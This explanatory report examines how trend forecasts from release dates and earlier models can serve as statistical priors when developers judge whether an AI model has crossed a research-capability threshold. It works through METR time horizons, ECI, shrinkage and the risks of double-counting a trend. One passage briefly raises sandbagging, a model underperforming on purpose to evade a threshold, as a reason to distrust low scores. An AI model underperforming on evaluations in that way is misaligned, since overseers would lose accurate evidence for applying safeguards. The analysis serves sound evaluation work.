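# Using Trend Forecasts as Priors When Judging AI Research Capability Thresholds

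## What a threshold declaration rests on

A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, that obliges an AI developer to act once one of its systems reaches it. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a system dangerous and how the company will respond. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of twelve such policies by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems; nine of them contain capability thresholds. Some thresholds concern biological weapons or cyberattacks, and others concern the ability to do AI research. Doing AI research is not directly harmful, but a system that can do the work of AI researchers could shorten the wait for the next, more capable system, and developers fear that new risks would then arrive faster than they can find and contain them.

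OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with where those researchers stood in 2024. This is a level threshold, because it describes what a system can do. The higher "Critical" threshold covers fully automated AI research. A model can reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The second test is a rate threshold, because it compares the pace of AI progress with an earlier period. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

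A declaration is a formal statement of whether a system has reached a capability threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Reaching High in self-improvement commits the company to a set security standard. Reaching Critical commits it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

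In the clearest recent case, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it declared in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. OpenAI had begun adding safeguards when it first suspected this. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored every run in which the model used tools, and paused internal work that did not comply. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing.

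Declarations that a model falls below a threshold attract less notice. Later in September OpenAI stated that two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, do not reach High in AI self-improvement. That is also a claim about ability, and if it is wrong, a capable system goes without the safeguards the framework requires.

### From the wording to the test

No test directly measures whether a model would help every researcher in a company as much as a mid-career engineer would, so evaluators test related tasks and infer the rest. For Astra, OpenAI used five evaluations that each covered part of the research job: debugging experiments, writing fast low-level code for the company's own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model by further training, and competing in data-science contests.

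The debugging evaluation consists of only 41 real bugs, which took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 bugs, which was below the company's "indicative threshold" for High. If the bugs are independent draws from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of that score is about 6.5 percentage points, so chance could easily shift it by two or three bugs in either direction. The other evaluations also have limits. The small-model training task gives the system a single graphics processor, and OpenAI notes that success there does not show an ability to run training at full scale.

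The tests also change. OpenAI moved away from two older measures because models were close to the maximum score on one and the other contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. A replacement suite may be better, but few earlier models have scores on it for comparison. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

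### Measuring ability in hours

Forecasting the next model's capabilities requires a measure that covers many models over several years. Two are available, but neither directly measures research ability.

The better known is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR assembles software and research tasks, measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and has the AI system attempt them. It then fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50%. People often misread the result. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, explains that a four-hour horizon means the system can replace four hours of human labour about half the time, not that it works alone for four hours (it usually finishes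 much sooner).

The same author warns that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Horizons seem to vary within AI research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours it reached 35%. The 50% point on OpenAI's own work was therefore a few hours at most, and success varied widely around the average, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A threshold stated in hours of METR time horizon is a stand-in for one stated in research ability. According to the METR author, converting one into the other would require measuring how long people spend prompting the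 system, waiting for it and checking its output.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Epoch's statistical method uses the benchmark scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own version, AECI, which adds internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones. ECI draws on more evidence than the time horizon does, but an ECI score has no everyday meaning, unlike a time horizon of "five hours of work".

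Analysts handle time horizons on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling counts as one step, mainly because horizons have grown exponentially. METR found that the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On a logarithmic scale that growth is a straight line, which is easy to extend. The errors are multiplicative too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. In minutes, the interval extends much farther above the estimate than below it, but in doublings it runs from 0.9 below to 1.2 above, which is close to even. ECI needs no conversion, because on any one benchmark equal steps in the index already multiply the odds of success by equal factors.

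### How thin the evidence is

METR's task suite is the best public instrument of its kind, but it has only a handful of tasks at the lengths that matter for the newest models, and most of their durations are estimates. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer.

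METR computes its intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the tasks and runs many times, recomputes the horizon each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. With the older suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. The METR author wrote of having no idea whether the true value behind a similar estimate was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

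Bootstrapping does not capture every source of error. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though the models were the same. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise within runs, with a small share due to new testing software. It also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which shifted the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Human times are another source of error. Different reasonable conventions for measuring them could move a horizon by more than a quarter, according to the METR author, and consistently misjudging the times for long tasks would distort the estimates for recent models most.

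In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so it can show that a model has reached that horizon but gives little evidence of how far beyond it the model can go.

### What a forecast could add

Before testing a new model, evaluators already know when it came out, roughly how much computing went into its training, and how its predecessors performed, and they use this knowledge informally. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists "relative capability assessments" among common practices. In such an assessment, a developer compares a new model with one it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can usually conclude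 without more elaborate tests that it is below the threshold.

Statistics has a more explicit way of combining expectations with evaluation results. The prior is the probability one gives to each possible level of capability before seeing the results, which are the evidence. The posterior is the probability one gives to each level after combining the prior with the evidence.

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people screened, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so someone with a positive result has about a 2% chance of having the disease. If the same test is given to 1,000 patients whose symptoms already give them a one-in-five chance of having the disease, it will flag 200 who are ill and 40 who are not, so a positive result means an 83% chance of disease. The test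 is the same in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

To apply this to AI, suppose a developer has set a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. The trend of earlier models points to 16 hours for its new model, with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between 9 and 28 hours. The evaluation gives a reading of 64 hours, with a standard error of one doubling. (That error is a little wider than METR's published intervals imply, which seems fair because hardly any tasks are that long.) In doublings, the threshold is 1.3 above the forecast and 0.7 below the reading. The model has probably reached the threshold if judged by the reading alone, but probably hasn't if judged by the forecast alone. A formula that weights each by its precision combines the two into one posterior.

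The argument for counting the forecast is the same as the argument for a doctor considering how likely a disease was before the test. A noisy test will sometimes give a score that is far too high, and a developer that takes every score at face value will halt work or buy expensive safeguards for models that do not need them. When a model scores well below its trend, the forecast is also a reason to suspect that the test missed something, perhaps because the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI lists that possibility, known as sandbagging, among the risks it studies, and one of its proposed responses is to use a cautious upper bound in place of the raw score.

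The medical comparison also makes the forecast look better supported than it is. Doctors know how common a disease is from counting large numbers of patients, while METR's revised trend is based on 14 models that it tested again and three older ones carried over from the previous suite. A forecast can also predict where a model will fall on a scale without showing what the model will be able to do at that point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, proposes shared capability thresholds that rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, extrapolates that new capabilities may appear when the logarithm of that measure falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. He does not know which capabilities those would be, according to Exame's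 *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

The more serious objection is that developers set thresholds to catch a system more capable than they expected, and a trend forecast describes what they expected. In the invented example, a developer that discounts the 64-hour reading because the trend pointed to 16 hours may be correcting for a lucky run on a few long tasks, or it may be dismissing the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch. The weight the forecast deserves depends on how often new models depart from the trend, and by how much.

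## How a forecast and a noisy evaluation combine

If a forecast's errors and an evaluation's errors both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the weight the forecast deserves depends only on how far new models usually land from the trend and how far the evaluation's reading usually lands from a model's true ability. Statisticians express both as variances, which are squared standard deviations.

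### The update formula

Let θ stand for a new model's true time horizon in doublings, so that θ = 4 means 2⁴, or 16 hours. Before the evaluation, the forecast gives θ a normal distribution with mean m and variance V. The evaluation then produces a reading y, which has a normal distribution around θ with variance E. Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of any value of θ proportional to its prior probability, multiplied by the probability of getting the reading y if that value were the true one. Multiplying two bell curves means adding their exponents:

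−(θ − m)² / 2V − (y − θ)² / 2E

The sum is a quadratic in θ, as each of its parts is, so the posterior is a bell curve too. Collecting the terms in θ² gives its precision, which is the reciprocal of its variance, as 1/V + 1/E. Collecting the terms in θ gives its mean:

(m/V + y/E) / (1/V + 1/E)

The posterior mean is therefore an average of the forecast and the reading, each weighted by its precision. Multiplying top and bottom by VE gives a handier form:

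posterior mean = m + w(y − m), where w = V / (V + E)

An evaluator using this formula starts at the forecast and moves a fraction w of the way towards the reading. The fraction is close to 1 when the forecast is wide and close to 0 when the evaluation is noisy.

In the running example, the forecast is 4 doublings (16 hours), the reading is 6 (64 hours) and the threshold is 5.32 (40 hours). The forecast's standard deviation of 0.8 gives V = 0.64, and the evaluation's standard error of one doubling gives E = 1. The weight on the evaluation is 0.64 / 1.64, or 0.39. The posterior mean is 4 + 0.39 × 2 = 4.78 doublings, or about 27 hours. On the scale of hours this is the median, and the mean is nearer 30 because the distribution is skewed upwards. The posterior variance is VE / (V + E) = 0.39, so the standard deviation is 0.62 doublings. The threshold is 0.54 doublings, or 0.87 standard deviations,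 above the posterior mean, so the probability that the model is above the threshold is 19%.

That probability was 5% based on the forecast alone. The evaluation raised it considerably, but it is still far below the 75% that the reading gives by itself. The reading would have to be about 168 hours, more than four times the threshold, for the posterior probability to exceed one half.

Repeating the evaluation makes the same forecast count for much less. If four independent evaluations of the same quantity average 64 hours, the variance of their average is a quarter of a single evaluation's, so E = 0.25. The weight on the evaluations rises to 0.72, the posterior median to 43 hours, and the probability of being above the threshold to 61%.

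That calculation depends heavily on the four runs being independent. Runs of one task suite share the same tasks and the same estimates of how long people need for them, so their errors are correlated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average falls only to 0.625, and the probability of being above the threshold is 29% instead of 61%. Repeated attempts at a single task add even less information. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

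### What the formula leaves out

When the forecast is reassuring, a noisier evaluation can make the combined answer more reassuring, which should worry anyone who wants to use the formula for safety. Suppose the evaluation in the running example is twice as noisy, with a standard error of two doublings, and the reading is still 64 hours. The weight on the evaluation drops to 0.14 and the probability of being above the threshold drops to 8%. This problem isn't hypothetical. An update for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

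The running example spreads its error evenly around the reading, but the error in real evaluations can be uneven. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of about 12 hours. The interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above, so a normal error of one doubling gives somewhat too much probability to low values and too little to high ones.

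The formula also assumes that the evaluation is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. In an analysis METR published in March 2026, the statistician Alexander Barry found reasons to think that recent horizons tend to be overestimates. He calculated that 80% of METR's task-length estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this could lower the horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, although Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% correction would lower the 64-hour reading in the running example to 45 hours. The probability of being above the threshold would then be 57% based on the evaluation alone and 12% based on the evaluation and forecast combined.

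Averaging cannot remove errors that the forecast and the reading share. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. Such an error would move earlier models' horizons as well as the new one's, so it would shift the forecast along with the reading. The two could agree perfectly and still both be wrong by more than the distance between the running example's reading and its threshold.

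### What a flat prior assumes

A developer who distrusts trend forecasts might prefer to leave them out. In the formula, this means letting V grow without limit, so that w approaches 1 and the posterior mean approaches the reading. The prior is then flat in doublings, and the probability of being above the threshold is the 75% given above.

A prior that is flat in doublings is a strong claim about the world, not a neutral choice. It makes a true horizon between 512 and 1,024 hours exactly as likely as one between 8 and 16, even though the model's predecessors make the longer range far less plausible. Suppose the evaluation gives a reading of 64 hours. The model's true horizon could be 16 hours, with the evaluation two doublings too high, or 256 hours, with the evaluation two doublings too low. Under the flat prior, these explanations are equally probable. Under the forecast, a 256-hour model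 would be five standard deviations from the trend, so the 16-hour explanation is overwhelmingly more likely.

An evaluator who uses a flat prior must also choose which scale it is flat on. Suppose the evaluator makes every number of hours equally likely, instead of every number of doublings. The interval from 512 to 1,024 hours is 64 times as long as the interval from 8 to 16, so it now gets 64 times the prior probability. Multiplying this prior by the same bell curve moves the peak up by 0.69 doublings (the natural logarithm of 2, times the variance of 1). The posterior median becomes 103 hours, and the probability of being above the threshold becomes 91%. The evaluator could also use a prior that is flat in the number of tasks of the given length that a person completes in a year, which is proportional to one divided by the hours. The peak then moves down by 0.69 doublings instead of up,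 and the probability of being above the threshold is 49%.

The same reading gives 49%, 75% or 91% under three priors that each treat "all values" as equally likely, but on a different scale. The choice of scale therefore determines a good part of a result that the evaluator meant to base on the evidence.

Doublings suit time horizons better than hours do, since horizons have grown exponentially and their errors are multiplicative, but doublings aren't a uniform measure of capability either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that any measure of AI capability has a natural scale. He notes that if capability were proportional to the horizon in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it, an absurd result that doublings avoid. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each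 of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems and compared this with the time people need. Difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly linear relationship should hold for tasks longer than those in METR's suite.

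The flat prior is useful for reporting the evaluation on its own, so that readers with different forecasts can each add theirs. The choice of flat prior also matters less as the evidence improves. With four independent evaluations averaging 64 hours, the three flat priors give 84%, 91% and 96%. But developers now have the precision of a single evaluation with few long tasks, and at that precision any choice of prior materially affects the result.

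### The case for shrinkage

Shrinkage moves an estimate from the reading towards the value that the prior favours. The strongest argument for it doesn't depend on believing a forecast. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein studied how to estimate several unknown quantities from one noisy measurement of each. He proved that, with three or more quantities, a shrinkage estimator has a smaller expected total squared error than using each measurement as its own estimate, whatever the true values are. He and Willard James later wrote down such an estimator explicitly.

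The James–Stein estimator pulls all of the measurements towards a common point. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati (2025), in *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, give the version that shrinks towards the average of the measurements. Suppose that there are d of them, each with an error variance of 1, and let S be the sum of their squared distances from their average. The estimator keeps this fraction of each distance:

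1 − (d − 3) / S

This expression estimates the weight w. Measurements vary more widely than the true values because the errors add their own variance, so the spread of the measurements reflects V + E. The term (d − 3) / S estimates 1 / (V + E), and with E = 1 the whole expression estimates V / (V + E). A forecaster can therefore estimate the variance from the group of measurements instead of assuming it, an approach known as empirical Bayes. Ghosh and colleagues also note that a Bayesian with a flat prior would use the raw measurements as estimates, so Stein's result counts as an argument against flat priors.

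Their formula for the expected error shows how large the gain can be. Take 17 models, the number behind METR's revised trend, and suppose that their true values scatter around a common centre with the running example's standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, while each evaluation has a standard error of one doubling. Using the raw readings, the expected total squared error is 17. With shrinkage it is about 8.5. (Real models scatter around a rising line instead of a fixed centre. Estimating the slope of the line as well uses up a little of the gain.)

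Bradley Efron and Carl Morris gave the best-known demonstration of shrinkage in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975). They used the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict how each would hit for the rest of the season. Shrinking the averages towards the group's mean cut the total squared error to less than a third of what the unadjusted averages gave.

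### What shrinkage costs an exceptional model

Stein's guarantee covers the total error, so individual estimates can get worse. Shrinkage worked well overall for Efron and Morris's 18 baseball players, but it didn't help with Roberto Clemente, the one outstanding hitter among them. He had the highest early average, .400, which shrinkage lowered to about .290. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate was about as far below his later average as the raw one was above it.

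The same calculation is more troubling for AI models, because a capability threshold is meant to catch the outstanding ones. Suppose a model's true ability is δ doublings above its forecast. In the running example, the raw reading has an expected squared error of 1. The shrunken estimate has less random error, w² or 0.15, but it falls short of the truth by (1 − w)δ on average, which adds 0.37δ² to the squared error. The raw reading is therefore more accurate once δ exceeds 1.5 doublings, which corresponds to a true horizon of about 46 hours. Under the forecast, only 3% of models are that far above trend, so shrinkage is the better policy nearly all the time. But only 5% are above the 40-hour threshold, so the raw reading would be more accurate for about three in five of the models the threshold is meant to catch.

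Suppose a model's true horizon is 64 hours, and a developer declares the threshold reached whenever the probability that it has been reached passes one half. With a flat prior in doublings, the developer misses this model 25% of the time. With the forecast as the prior, the measured horizon has to pass 168 hours, and the developer misses the model 92% of the time. The forecast does reduce false alarms. For a model with a true horizon of 16 hours, the flat prior leads to a false alarm 9% of the time, while the forecast almost never does. Which error is worse depends on the consequences of each, and a developer can choose a cut-off other than one half.

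Efron and Morris proposed a compromise to address this problem: shrink every estimate, but cap how far any one can move. With a cap of one standard error, the estimate in the running example would stop at 32 hours. A normal prior's pull has no cap and grows in proportion to the reading's distance from the forecast, however extreme the reading. Priors with heavier tails exist largely to prevent this.

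### Priors already inside METR's horizons

Published time horizons already contain assumptions that behave like priors, so evaluators are not choosing between raw numbers and numbers with a prior mixed in. So far, these assumptions concern the shape of a curve rather than the trend over time.

As of March 2026, METR fits each model separately. It describes a model with two numbers, the 50% horizon h and a slope β. The chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person t hours is

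p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

When t equals h, the predicted probability of success is 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks so that no family dominates. It estimates each model's horizon without using other models' results or release dates, then draws its trend line through the estimates.

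Until 3 March 2026, however, METR's procedure also subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when searching for the best fit. Such penalties are used to prevent extreme estimates, and this one is mathematically the same as a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero. It made every curve a little shallower than the data warranted. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, and few are long enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty raised the estimated horizon for strong models. It lowered the estimate for weak ones. METR described the penalty as a mistake, and removing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

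A prior that nobody had intended as a statement about AI capability had therefore raised the newest estimates and lowered some of the oldest, making the trend look slightly steeper than it was. More generally, the fitted slope can matter a lot when there are few long tasks. Barry showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and removing them allowed a steeper one.

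Barry then tried a more sensible penalty, which pulled each model's slope towards the average slope of all the models. To test it, he left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and checked how well they predicted the models' results on the missing family. The predictions kept improving as he strengthened the pull. At the limit, all models share a single slope, and that version beat every other curve he tried on both of his measures of accuracy. This is Stein's result applied to slopes. The estimates of each model's slope are so noisy that ignoring the differences between models works better than trying to measure them.

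The shared slope makes a sizeable difference. Barry's figures imply that it lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8, a difference of half a doubling. The same change would lower the running example's 64-hour reading to 45 hours. As Barry stressed, such changes stay within METR's intervals, but they would still affect a declaration that uses the central estimate.

### Sharing more than a slope

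Nguyen and Fithian started from the shared slope and replaced METR's straight line between log human time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI systems in the data. Barry had tried giving each system its own flexible curve and got no improvement. The shared curve beat the shared-slope baseline on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures of accuracy on held-out task families. A second, more elaborate model, in which each task has its own difficulty and tasks in a family resemble each other, also beat the baseline on all 12. That model comes from item-response theory, the branch of statistics that educational testers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together.

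The improvement is of limited use for threshold decisions because most of it came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, whose estimates sometimes moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the new curves nearly coincide with the old one because better statistics can't make up for a shortage of long tasks.

More importantly here, the two statisticians left out release dates. These "are used nowhere in the model", they write, so the exponential growth in their plots is a finding and not an assumption. They pool tasks and curve shapes. Each task's estimated difficulty is a posterior mean that combines the systems' results on that task with what its human time would predict, so difficulties shrink towards the spline. But the model does not pull a newly released system's estimated ability towards what its release date would suggest.

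Evaluators elsewhere routinely use priors. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that decides during an evaluation when it has collected enough results. The tool assumes by default that a model's average success rate on a group of items is probably around the middle of the range, and it pools information across the items in the group. In nine trials it would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned runs with almost no change in the scores. As a safeguard, when the measured success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of its uncertainty interval by five before deciding whether to stop, because even a rare success may be the first sign of a dangerous ability.

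Epoch has moved its index in the same direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version of ECI that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Bayesian models need priors, so anyone combining an ECI score with a forecast has to know what those priors are. For example, a prior centred on the average of all models would lower the newest and strongest model's score the most, even though it uses no dates.

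### Putting the trend into the estimate

Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reanalysed METR's results with a single Bayesian model, an approach that METR and Nguyen and Fithian avoided. The model jointly estimates the difficulty of each task, the ability of each AI system, and the path of ability over time. It treats a system's ability as the trend's value on its release date plus a random departure of its own. The trend acts as a prior for every system, and the model estimates from the data how tightly systems cluster around it. The estimate for any one system is therefore a compromise between its own results and the trend, as in the update formula, although the arithmetic is more complicated because successes and failures aren't normally distributed.

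A joint model automatically carries the uncertainty in the horizon estimates into the trend line, whereas METR has to use bootstrapping to do this. When a system has few informative results, its estimate also draws on the results of other systems, an approach that Stein's argument supports.

It is hard to decide which trend to use. Moss tried four shapes: a linear trend, which is ordinary exponential growth in the time horizon; a quadratic trend, which speeds up; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and a saturating trend, which levels off. On METR's data up to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, their scores on a standard measure of how well they predicted held-out results differed by at most about 6 points, and their calibration was nearly identical, but they gave different forecasts. The table gives Moss's average dates for reaching a 50% time horizon of one month and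 of 125 years, a level used in the AI Futures group's forecasts of fully automated coding, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Trend in Moss's model | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
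| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months with the linear trend (interval 3.7 to 5.1). The linear and quadratic trends reach a one-month horizon ten months apart, which is more than two doublings at that pace and as large as the gap between the forecast and the reading in the running example. Two evaluators who agreed about all the past data could therefore hold priors that far apart for a model released in late 2027.

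A METR researcher objected that METR's results go back to 2019 and that the more exotic curves would probably fit them badly. Moss then added the older AI models and still found the scores within about 3 points of one another, though the data now had a bend that no single smooth curve handled well. Korenblit, a student who followed up Moss's work, fitted a trend with a break in early 2024 and found that the slope after the break was more than seven times the slope before it. A method that weights statistical models by their predictions gave this version 64% of the weight against a straight line, which Korenblit called a lean and not a clear win. Moss also warned that all the intervals are too narrow, because the statistical model treats human task times as exactly known.

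Moss's approach makes the estimate for a single new system depend on a choice that the evidence barely constrains. The estimate is better than METR's if the trend is right, but if the system is the first to follow a new and faster trend, the model will attribute part of its advance to luck.

### Counting the trend twice

An evaluator can use a trend forecast as a prior, or use estimates that already include one, but doing both counts the trend twice. This mistake is easy to make because an estimate already shrunk toward the trend looks like any other estimate with an interval.

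Suppose the evaluators in the running example had used the forecast and published their posterior of 27 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.62 doublings. An official at the company mistakes this for the raw evaluation result and combines it with the same 16-hour forecast. The published figure looks more precise than the original reading, so it gets a weight of 0.62. The new median is 22 hours, and the probability of being above the threshold is 4.5%, compared with 4.9% from the forecast alone. A reading of four times the forecast has therefore slightly lowered the probability that the model is above the threshold, even though each step looked reasonable.

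An official who knows which prior the evaluators used can remove its effect by subtraction, because the update adds precisions. The posterior precision is 1 / 0.39, or 2.56, and the forecast contributed 1 / 0.64, or 1.56. The difference is 1, which gives the evaluation's standard error of one doubling. Subtracting the precision-weighted means in the same way recovers the reading of 64 hours. An official who doesn't know the prior can't do this, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish the unshrunken reading alongside their conclusions. METR's horizons and those of Nguyen and Fithian can be combined with a trend forecast directly, since neither already includes a trend. Ability estimates from a model like Moss's need this correction first.

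An analyst can also count the trend twice through the variance. The analyst might estimate how far models typically land from the trend by measuring the scatter of past estimates around it. If those estimates have already been pulled towards the trend, the measured scatter will be too small. With the running example's variances, the true scatter is 0.8 doublings, but the scatter of the shrunken estimates is only 0.5. Using 0.5 in the formula would give the 64-hour reading a weight of 0.2 and put the chance that the model is above the threshold at 2%.

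Finally, a joint model uses the new system's own results to estimate the trend that serves as that system's prior. Because those results are the latest point on the line, they affect the slope more than most points do. If they are high, they pull the trend up, and the forecast and the evaluation seem to agree more than they should. The forecast in the running example uses only earlier systems. A developer that wants its prior to be a check on the evaluation has to fit the trend without the new system.

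## Forecasting a new model from release date, compute and earlier models

In the running example, the forecast of 16 hours is given. In practice, a forecaster has to derive this figure from the release date, the training compute and the record of earlier models.

### Extending the line

The release date is the easiest input to get. METR takes the models that set a new record when they came out and fits a straight line through the logarithms of their time horizons:

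log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so 1/b is the doubling time in days. The forecast for a new model is the height of the line at its release date. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) points out that this regression treats every estimated horizon as exact. With METR's first task suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned 3.5 doublings and the interval for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, spanned 1.8, but the regression gave both models equal weight.

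METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its original line, which means that release dates accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The high figure partly reflects how much horizons grew, from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Almost any rising line would account for most of a change that large. A line can have a very high R² and still miss a change of pace in its last two years, which matter most to a forecaster.

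The answer therefore depends heavily on which years go into the fit. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 196 days using models since 2019, 131 days using models since 2023, and 89 days using models since 2024. Suppose the latest model has a horizon of 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the next one will come out 183 days later. The table shows the forecast for each starting year. The last column shows the result of the update formula when that forecast replaces the running example's 16 hours and the other numbers stay the same.

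| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast after 183 days | Days until the line reaches 40 hours | Probability of being above 40 hours after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 23 hours | 340 | 36% |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 32 hours | 228 | 54% |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 50 hours | 155 | 77% |

With the same evaluation result, the model is probably below the threshold or probably above it, depending on the trend's start date, a choice unrelated to the model. METR's published uncertainty does not cover this choice. Its interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts of 26 to 39 hours, all below the threshold. The forecast also depends on the task suite. With METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give a forecast of 38 hours instead of 50.

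*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one trend line to data starting in 2019 and another to data starting in 2023, then extends both to the dates when they reach a working day, a 40-hour week, a month and a year. Its ranges come from resampling the models 10,000 times, so they reflect variation among the chosen models but leave out the uncertainty in METR's task sample. This makes them too narrow.

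That paper also follows METR in dropping models with horizons above 16 hours, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks as unreliable. The rule is sensible for reporting individual models, but it can bias the slope. A model with a true horizon near 16 hours stays in the fit if its measured horizon happens to be low and drops out if it happens to be high. The recent end of the line then comes out too low, and the doubling time too long. There is also less and less recent data to fit. METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so a forecast for a model released in November has to extend the line by about half a year.

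A trend line fitted to record-setting models forecasts the next record-setter, not every new model. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored about 140 on ECI in October 2025, when the best public model scored about 150. Using the record trend to forecast Haiku's score would have overestimated it by about eight months of progress.

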